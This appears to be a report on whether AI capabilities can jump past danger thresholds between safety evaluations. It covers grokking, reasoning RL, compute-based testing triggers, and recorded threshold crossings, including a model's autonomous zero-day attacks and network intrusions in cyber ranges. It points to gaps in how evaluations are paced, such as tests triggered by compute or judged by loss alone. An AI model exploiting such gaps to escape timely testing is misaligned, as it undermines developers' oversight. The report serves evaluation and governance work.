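Even if the quantization model is right, nearly all of the steps it predicts are harmless. Learning one new skill could take an AI system past a danger threshold unnoticed only if the network learns that skill all at once. The system must also already have the other skills the task requires, and enough of the task must depend on the new one.

Suppose a developer uses 100 break-in exercises, with an alarm at 30% and a threshold at 60%, and its model solves 25 of them. If 40 of the unsolved exercises require only one further skill, such as noticing that a command has failed, a model that learns it will jump from 25% to 65%. If each of the 40 requires a different skill, the score will rise one point at a time, and the alarm will go off after five. In Michaud and colleagues' model of learning, performance likewise rises sharply if a task depends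 on one skill or on several that networks learn at about the same time, and gradually if networks learn the skills at widely different times.

Some abrupt steps are bound to fall between any two tests. If a developer quadruples training compute by doubling both the size of its model and the amount of text, the formulas with a = 0.083 give about 90% more skills, while the remaining loss falls by only about 5%. The developer would see a small, predictable improvement in loss, even though the old model lacked nearly half of the new model's skills.

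If the theory is right, a developer could also estimate when a model would learn a hazardous skill by measuring how often that skill helps to predict the training text. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this for a skill such as fixing a failed virology experiment. The estimate would also change with the data, since doubling the share of relevant text would halve the total amount of training text needed to learn the skill.

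### Switching between solutions

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives another reason to expect sudden changes. Different settings of a network's parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour. Some solutions keep working after many kinds of small change to the parameters, while others need precise settings. The learning coefficient, λ, measures this difference. It is lower for the more tolerant solutions, which are simpler in this sense.

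The theory describes an ideal learner that considers all possible settings at once and gives more weight to those that fit the data. For such a learner, each solution has a cost of approximately

cost ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples and the loss is the average per example. The learner strongly prefers the solution with the lowest cost. With little data, a simple solution can win even if it fits less well. As n grows, the first term grows faster than the second, so a more complex solution with a lower loss eventually takes over.

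For example, suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.45 and a λ of 50. The learner favours them equally at about 7,100 examples. At 6,700 examples, it favours the simple solution by more than ten million to one. With 12% more data, at 7,500 examples, it favours the complex one by more than ten million to one.

Real training adjusts a single network step by step, so the network can stay with one solution long after the ideal learner would have switched, or never find the better one. The theory therefore explains why sudden switches are possible, but not when they will happen in practice.

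*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that estimates of λ change during training at about the same points as known developments, such as the formation of attention patterns. So far, researchers have matched these changes to developments only after training finished.

Varma and colleagues (2023) gave a related account of grokking, as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a generalising one that achieves the same result with smaller parameters. From this they predicted that a network that had learned to generalise could go back to memorising if its training continued on too little data, and their experiments confirmed it.

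### From small networks to frontier models

In the classic grokking experiments, a network trains on the same few thousand examples over and over. Large language models train on enormous collections of text in which most passages appear only a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later. Barez and colleagues note that no study has shown that the numerical findings from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

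It also matters whether an ability appears abruptly during training or as models get larger. In the study of induction heads, models of many sizes gained the ability to use earlier text after roughly the same amount of training, and ended up at about the same level. Comparing the finished models, apart from those with only one layer, would therefore have shown no jump. Within a single training run, the transition happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. That is only a doubling of training compute, so a developer testing at every fourfold increase could have missed it entirely. For the large models in the study, it happened within the first 1% to 2% of training, long before anyone would have run a dangerous capability evaluation.

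A sudden change late in a training run would be more worrying, especially for a developer that tests a partly trained model and then continues training it. A developer that tests only finished models needs to know whether a somewhat larger run would reach a sudden change that the last run did not.

Some toy networks do learn skills abruptly as they get larger. In the experiment with 500 puzzles, networks below a rough threshold size for each puzzle failed to learn it. In larger models, the tipping points that Du and colleagues found depended on loss instead of size. The sharp drops in loss on single tokens in the Pythia models are less convincing, because Michaud and colleagues had only one model of each size and warn that random variation between training runs could have produced some of the drops.

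Large models also learn many things at once, which smooths their average scores but not necessarily their scores on each ability. In percolation, the transition becomes sharper as the number of components grows. Gradual changes in many parts can also produce a sudden change in the whole. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which individual attention heads gradually learned to copy patterns, while their combined effect appeared abruptly.

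Recent studies have looked for sudden learning in individual tokens and examples. Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on each of a million tokens through five training runs and found sudden rises and falls at consistent points across the runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways. According to Barez and colleagues, some groups corresponded to concepts that the model learned abruptly, with no visible sudden change in the overall loss. Because loss on a single example is a continuous measure, these results count against the view that scoring creates all sudden changes. But learning to predict one kind of token is a far smaller achievement than learning to carry out an attack.

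Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, tracked the words a 3.6-million-parameter model produced as it trained on Shakespeare. The statistics of those words changed abruptly when the model moved from fragments to coherent words, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is consistent with the other findings, but the model was tiny and the skill it learned was spelling.

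Barez and colleagues still regard it as an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Could a look inside give early warning?

In the clock arithmetic experiment, the rotation method began to form about 8,000 epochs before the score jumped, so a tester who knew what to look for would have had a long warning. With similar warning of a hazardous skill, a developer could prepare safeguards while the model still failed every ordinary test.

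It is hard to know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues could first study a network that had finished training, but a developer has no such network for a dangerous ability that no model has yet. The measures also didn't show when the jump would come, even though they rose steadily before it.

A sign of progress on one skill may fail for a very similar one. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tracked the progress of grokking on several arithmetic operations. A few frequencies came to dominate the network as it learned modular addition, whereas the useful sign for multiplication was a change in the shape of the waves. Someone monitoring multiplication with the measure for addition could miss the progress.

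Networks can also reach similar results in different ways. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the grammatical attention pattern, BERT's loss fell early through a different mechanism, but the model never acquired the complex grammatical abilities. Barez and colleagues add that different components can carry out the same method as training proceeds. Failing to find a known precursor is therefore weak evidence that an ability is far from emerging.

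Estimates of λ avoid part of this problem, since researchers don't have to specify a mechanism beforehand. Wang and colleagues (2025) applied them to individual attention heads and found a mechanism that nobody had described before. But the estimates take a lot of computing, and researchers have tested this version only on toy models. Researchers also can't tell from a change in λ whether a model is learning something dangerous or harmless, so a developer could use it mainly as a reason to run more tests.

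Lubana and colleagues suggest starting from tasks that improve at the same time. If several tasks jump together, researchers can identify the skill they share, build a test for it, and use that test to estimate when another training run will reach the same point. For hacking, the shared skill might be keeping track of what an attacker already controls. A developer could build the test on one model and then try to predict the jump in the next. Training runs seem similar enough for this to be worth trying. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that abilities usually appeared at similar stages in repeated runs, although a few runs differed substantially.

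Nearly all the evidence for internal precursors is still retrospective. Snell and colleagues predicted harmless abilities by fine-tuning, but nobody has used internal signs to predict safety-relevant abilities as successfully. Biderman and colleagues (2023) made the clearest attempt to forecast what a model will learn before anyone trains it, though on a narrower question. They used smaller models and partly completed training runs to predict which passages of text a large model would memorise.

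## Did reinforcement learning for reasoning cause a step change?

A model's capabilities can jump after its last assessment because of a sudden change during training or because its developer adopts a new training method. OpenAI adopted a new method for o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, which were the first widely used models to rely on reasoning RL. The full o1 followed in December. Earlier models answered more or less directly, whereas o1 first wrote a long chain of thought, hidden from the user, in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

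OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1's scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. On AIME, a qualifying contest for the US mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each problem.

### Why a compute rule could miss it

Some of the clearest public figures on how much computation reasoning training requires come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as its ordinary chatbot V3. DeepSeek reports that V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and that the extra training for R1 took about 147,000, adding about 5%. Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 on the ECI and R1, released 25 days later, at 139.7. The best models had been gaining about 8 points a year before 2024, so they would have taken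 roughly ten months to gain those 6.6 points.

Early gains from reasoning RL took little compute because developers had hardly used it before. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord attributes the impressive early gains to "starting from a very low base". To see how this affects a compute rule, suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute, and every tenfold increase in RL compute adds five points to a model's capability score.

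| RL compute | Total compute | Growth in total since the first row | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.1 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 101 | 1% | 5 |
| 10 | 110 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 200 | 2-fold | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 11-fold | 20 |

If the developer last tested at the point shown in the first row, OpenAI's old twofold rule would require another test after a gain of 15 points, Anthropic's fourfold rule after about 17, and Google's sixfold rule after about 18. By then, most of the gains that take little compute have already happened. Once RL takes up most of the compute, the same rules work much as they did for pretraining.

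Effective compute was supposed to prevent jumps between assessments by counting a better training method as more compute. But the companies planned to track it partly through pretraining loss, which the RL stage doesn't affect, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A developer that relied on loss would have recorded almost no growth in effective compute between DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

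The original policies also had other triggers. OpenAI's covered major algorithmic breakthroughs. Anthropic's and Google's required a test after three months of fine-tuning progress, and o1-preview came four months after GPT-4o, longer than that interval. OpenAI also evaluated o1 for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Laws were less prepared for the new method. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules for advanced AI in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

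### Did progress speed up in 2024?

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024. When Epoch AI divided models by type instead of date, it found that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models.

The break in the ECI comes five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models can't have caused everything that happened after the break. Part of the five-month gap could come from the method. When the data contain a sudden step up, fitting two straight lines that have to meet will tend to put the bend before the step, because the second line has to start rising early to reach the higher level.

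But progress in non-reasoning models sped up too. On Epoch AI's list, their best score hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). It then rose by 11 points in a year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with one almost as fast as the reasoning models' trend. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the first year may not have been so flat. Still, the figures suggest that better data, more RL for non-reasoning models and larger pretraining runs explain some of the acceleration.

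Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each predicted later ones. Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests. Across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. On the fourth, an index based on WeirdML's machine-learning problems, a single straight line with no acceleration worked best.

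Epoch AI also notes that, within the same few months, developers increased RL and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power for each answer. Scores over time can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Could the acceleration be a measurement artefact?

The ECI and the time horizon may not be independent evidence, because they could share the same bias. Both depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. If developers trained models on tasks similar to the tests, scores on both measures would have risen faster than general ability. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that separate current models well, so the tests change in response to the models.

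WeirdML fits this objection because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent RL has not focused on those conditions. But the evidence is thin because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

For dangerous capability evaluations, how much the objection matters depends on the danger. A computer can check whether an attack on a practice network has worked, so hacking is well suited to RL, and a jump confined to checkable tasks would still include hacking. A computer can't easily check whether someone has grown a virus. The 2024 acceleration is therefore a better guide to risks from cyberattacks than to risks from laboratory work, even if it is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

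### Equal loss, unequal ability

A more direct comparison became possible in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their past models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared these losses with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, to argue against relying on loss alone to limit the pace of AI development. The table uses values from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

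| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any other OpenAI model in the table but scores below both o1 and o3. OpenAI had scaled up its pretraining roughly tenfold for GPT-4.5, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A rule requiring a test after a fourfold increase in compute would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but could have missed the larger gain from GPT-4o to o1. Epoch AI's public index ranks the four models in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

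The Claude models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gained 2.9 points without any new reasoning method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode, gained another 7.6 points.

OpenAI's longer record also shows no pretraining improvement that could explain the 2024 acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, when it began to fall much faster. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

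The loss figures have weaknesses. OpenAI measured them on a small set of its own code, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, so it could distort the comparison with GPT-4 but not the one between GPT-4o and o1.

Kaplan's comparison shows convincingly that something after pretraining made the difference. It can't separate the effect of RL itself from the effect of letting the trained model think for longer, because the AECI scores include both.

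### One jump or a faster trend?

Before o1-mini, the highest score on Epoch AI's list was 130, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached in June 2024. At 8 points a year, the top score should have risen about 2 points over the next twelve weeks. o1-mini raised it by 6.6, and o1 added another 6 by December. Growth then continued at about 13 points a year until June 2026, so the early gain was a jump followed by a faster trend. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reports the same pattern for three of its measures, with reasoning models bringing a one-off rise and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI adds that several smoothly accelerating curves fit each measure well when considered separately, so the exact pace remains uncertain.

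Progress looks less dramatic when measured by time horizon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had earlier seen good arguments that much more RL might raise time horizons to eight hours by then. Instead, horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. That is roughly 50% faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump. The first use of reasoning RL may therefore have been unusual, and later increases in RL may have improved capabilities more gradually.

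In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the whole industry seemed to accelerate in 2024 because OpenAI, which then held the lead, accelerated. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, about a year apart. The rate of improvement in the best score across all companies did not double twice, because Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI.

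nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's acceleration was simply the effect of large-scale reasoning RL, arriving later than at OpenAI. METR offered a different explanation in November 2026, attributing most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI systems that help with research, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

As a rough check, the table uses Epoch AI's public scores to compare each company's strongest models at the start and end of several periods.

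| Company | Models compared | Period | ECI points gained | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 2.6 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o1 | May to December 2024 | 13.9 | 23 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2024 to April 2026 | 19.0 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.6 Sonnet | July 2023 to October 2024 | 14.8 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 to February 2025 | 7.5 | 22 |
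| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | February to November 2025 | 8.2 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 | November 2025 to June 2026 | 12.5 | 23 |

Both companies made a large gain with their first reasoning model. OpenAI's progress then stayed much faster than before, while Anthropic's returned to about 11 points a year for nine months before doubling. This counts somewhat against nostalgebraist's explanation, because Anthropic had already been using reasoning RL for months when its trend changed. But nostalgebraist could answer that the scale of RL matters more than when it was first used, and Anthropic hasn't published how much RL compute went into each model. Many of the scores are uncertain by 2 points or more, so the rates of progress over short periods are rough estimates.

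The lag between companies can help later developers predict their own gains. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet after o1 had shown what reasoning RL could do, so it could have expected a larger gain than its own record suggested. OpenAI had no such example when it trained o1.

### Can developers forecast gains from RL?

Pretraining had scaling laws long before any company set a testing interval. Similar research on RL appeared only after o1. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of running RL. They found that stable recipes follow an S-curve:

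score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the score before RL, C is the RL compute so far, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1 and a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a halfway point of 10,000 GPU-hours, it will score 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000 and 56% after 100,000.

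For their largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the score at 100,000. They also found that some recipes do better at first but have a lower ceiling, so comparing short runs can be misleading. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also reports long, steady improvement under RL, with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute, much as they do in the middle of an S-curve.

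These results are encouraging for a developer that has already begun RL and wants to predict the model's final performance. They are less helpful before training starts, because the performance ceiling depends on the training recipe and the developer has to run part of the training to estimate it. Khatri and colleagues also tested their models on mathematics problems like those used in training. A smooth curve on those problems wouldn't rule out a sudden gain on a hacking task that nobody measured during the run.

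Thinking time adds to the risk of a jump between assessments, since anyone can increase it after the last test without further training. Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer a question improves performance about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. If performance rises with the logarithm of each, a tenfold increase in RL compute has about the same effect as only a threefold increase in thinking time. A developer that tests its model with little thinking time could therefore miss a gain that would take several orders of magnitude more RL compute to achieve.

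Ord also argued that RL would soon become too expensive to scale up much further, so most later gains from this kind of training would need ever longer reasoning. ECI scores have kept rising since, but that doesn't refute him, because not all the recent gains came from RL. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining has also improved since late 2025.

### Does RL add abilities or bring out hidden ones?

If RL only makes a model better at using abilities it already has, a developer could look for those abilities before RL begins. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated whether RL is limited in this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reasoning RL, giving each model many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

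The RL-trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original models usually caught up and overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made good solutions more frequent but had somewhat narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving any problem in a set. RL raises that chance to 90% on 60% of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 54%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the pretrained model would solve about 99% of the problems at least once, while the trained model would solve only 60%.

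Such tests can exaggerate what the pretrained model knows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. But luck can't explain the whole result, because Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much harder.

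Other researchers have found that RL can teach models to solve problems they could not solve before. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded reliably, while the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The model improved most where it had been weakest. However, the original model had already been trained on R1's outputs, so the study did not compare RL with pretraining alone. The study also trained its model for longer than many earlier studies did, which may partly explain why their findings differ.

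If Yue and colleagues are right about hazardous skills too, a developer could give the pretrained model hundreds of attempts at each task and treat any task it solves even once as one that RL may make reliable. The developer could then partly predict a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1. If the ProRL result is more typical, repeated failures before RL would not show that the model will still lack the skill afterward, so the developer would have to test again during RL training.

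Even in the more favourable case, such a test, like PassUntil, needs an easy way to recognise success and works poorly on long tasks. The pretrained model may also follow instructions too poorly to act as an agent. Fine-tuning it first on a few worked examples, as Snell and colleagues did to bring out abilities early, could help it follow instructions and succeed more often.

### Sudden learning under RL

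DeepSeek highlighted what it called an "aha moment" in R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained with RL alone. Partway through training, the model wrote that it should stop and reconsider its solution. But its average score on AIME climbed from about 16% to more than 70% over thousands of training steps, with no comparable jump.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much sharper change. The researchers trained models on families of artificial programming problems that the models had failed at every attempt before this training. For a long stretch the models earned almost no reward, and then their accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. To achieve this, the researchers first gave partial credit for programs that passed some of the checks, because rewarding only full solutions provides no learning signal when a model never produces one.

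A little mathematics shows why RL can look sudden even if the model succeeds occasionally from the start. In the simplest case, where training repeatedly adjusts one number that controls the success rate p, each step changes p by an amount proportional to

p² × (1 − p)²

Learning is extremely slow when successes are rare and speeds up as they become more common. Under this formula, a model that starts at a 0.1% success rate and trains until it reaches 90% spends 97% of that time getting to 10%. A model that starts at 1% reaches 90% in about an eighth of the time. Real RL methods often give rare successes extra weight, which shortens the slow early phase, and large models learn many tasks together. The formula therefore illustrates the mechanism but can't predict how long a real run will take.

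A test before RL should therefore measure very low success rates precisely, since the difference between 0.1% and 1% could decide whether the skill appears early in the run or not at all. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Testing during the run may give little warning. In the example that starts at 0.1%, the success rate is still below 1% after 87% of the time needed to reach 90%, and a test with 20 attempts at that point would probably find no successes. If the reward includes partial credit, the developer could watch the recorded progress on earlier steps for a sign that the rise is near.

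## Which danger thresholds have been crossed since 2024, and was there warning?

Developers' announcements are the main public record of how much notice they get before a model becomes dangerous. The table lists five times since late 2024 that OpenAI or Anthropic announced that a model had reached a danger threshold, or that they could not rule this out. It also lists three lesser milestones, reached by o1-preview, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's High and Critical levels require stronger safeguards, which the Medium level in its first framework did not.

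| Model and date | Danger and level | Previous result | Earlier warning | New training method? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Biology, Medium | GPT-4o: Low | None known | Yes, reasoning RL | Tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Hacking, Google's alarm level | Earlier Gemini models: no alarm | This was the warning | Built-in reasoning | Tests |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biological and similar weapons, ASL-3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: below | February 2025 | None announced | Could not rule it out |
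| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology and chemistry, High | o3: below High | February and June 2025 | New tools | Precaution |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Hacking, High | GPT-5.2-Codex: below High | December 2025 | None announced | Precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking, a government test | No earlier model had finished it | Claude Opus 4.6 got partway | None announced | Tests |
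| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Hacking, Critical | GPT-5.6 Sol: High | August 2026, from tests of Astra itself | None announced | Could not rule it out, then tests |
| Anthropic's research as a whole, November 2026 | AI-assisted research, doubled pace | August report: less than doubled | Early November 2026 | Does not apply | Expectation |

### Thresholds declared as a precaution

OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In February 2025 it gave the same rating to deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, but warned that its models were close to being able to help novices too, which would make them High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the company warned of this again in June 2025. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could operate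 a browser and run code. It treated the agent as High but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice that much help.

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, in May 2025, when it switched on a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. In February, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had said there was a substantial chance that its next model would need them. In a small trial, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as people with only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had passed the threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, but it did not conclude that Opus 4 had passed it.

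In both cases the public had months of notice, and the safeguards were ready at release. But nobody has shown that either model was past the threshold. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, using the leading models of mid-2025, people with language models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people without them. The declarations may well have come before the ability did, as a developer would want from a precaution, so they are poor evidence of when the ability arrived.

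More than a year later, OpenAI still calls its High rating in biology precautionary. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The marks in the second column come from human experts' scores.

| Test | OpenAI's mark for High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
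| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, so it counts refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what the model knows. On the 60-question multiple-choice test, Astra got 38 right, refused about 16 and got the other 6 wrong. This puts it above the mark, but it would fall below if refusals counted as wrong answers. Astra got 86% of the questions it answered right, which is still above the mark, but the ones it refused may have been harder.

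Counting refusals this way can also make scores jump for reasons unrelated to ability. Astra refused more often than earlier models, and some of its adjusted scores rose a lot. OpenAI attributes most of that rise to safety training. It also suspects that two of the four tests are now too easy to tell strong models apart, and may retire them.

Hacking followed the same course half a year later. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that success on its capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a secret string of text, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It said it would plan as though any new model might be High. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI again called the rating a precaution. It later extended the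 same safeguards to its general-purpose GPT-5.4, according to the website AI Productivity. The warning was strong, but the score had risen 49 points in three months, far more than the 30-point buffer in the earlier example.

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case of a developer using a buffer as intended. Google found that the model had passed the alarm level for hacking but not the threshold itself, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

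### The first "Critical" rating

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in hacking if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only the goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, only High. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later with extra safeguards.

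In the most realistic test, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no hints, and it could run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours, using previously unreported flaws.

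The evidence from outside OpenAI is more mixed. The security company Irregular tested both models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that involve attacking real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Whether Astra can attack "many" hardened systems therefore depends partly on what counts as hardened. OpenAI had much better evidence for this rating than either company had for its precautionary ones, but the rating still required judgement.

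The gain was also very uneven, as the next table shows. The hacking scores are success rates. The biology scores measure how well a model predicts unpublished or withheld laboratory results, and OpenAI uses them to look for Critical ability in biology.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking: real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| Hacking: long attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Hacking: systems for isolating or filtering untrusted code and data | 5% | 45% |
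| Hacking: working out how a program works without its source code | 69% | 99% |
| Biology: which virus shells assemble properly | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Biology: which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Biology: how mutations change a protein | 0.30 | 0.40 |

All three biology scores are well below OpenAI's provisional marks of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.60. Someone who knew only that Astra was a much better model overall could not have predicted that it would reach the top level in hacking while its scores on two of the three biology tests barely changed.

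### The hardest simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since tested Astra and its successor separately. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. Zero Energy, the hardest range whose results it has published, simulates the internal network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

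The AI Security Institute deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges. Its Zero Energy range has no such route and follows many standard defensive practices, so a model has to find a way in that the designers did not plan. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome for three OpenAI models, and Constantin adds the times and costs.

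| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault in the institute's equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

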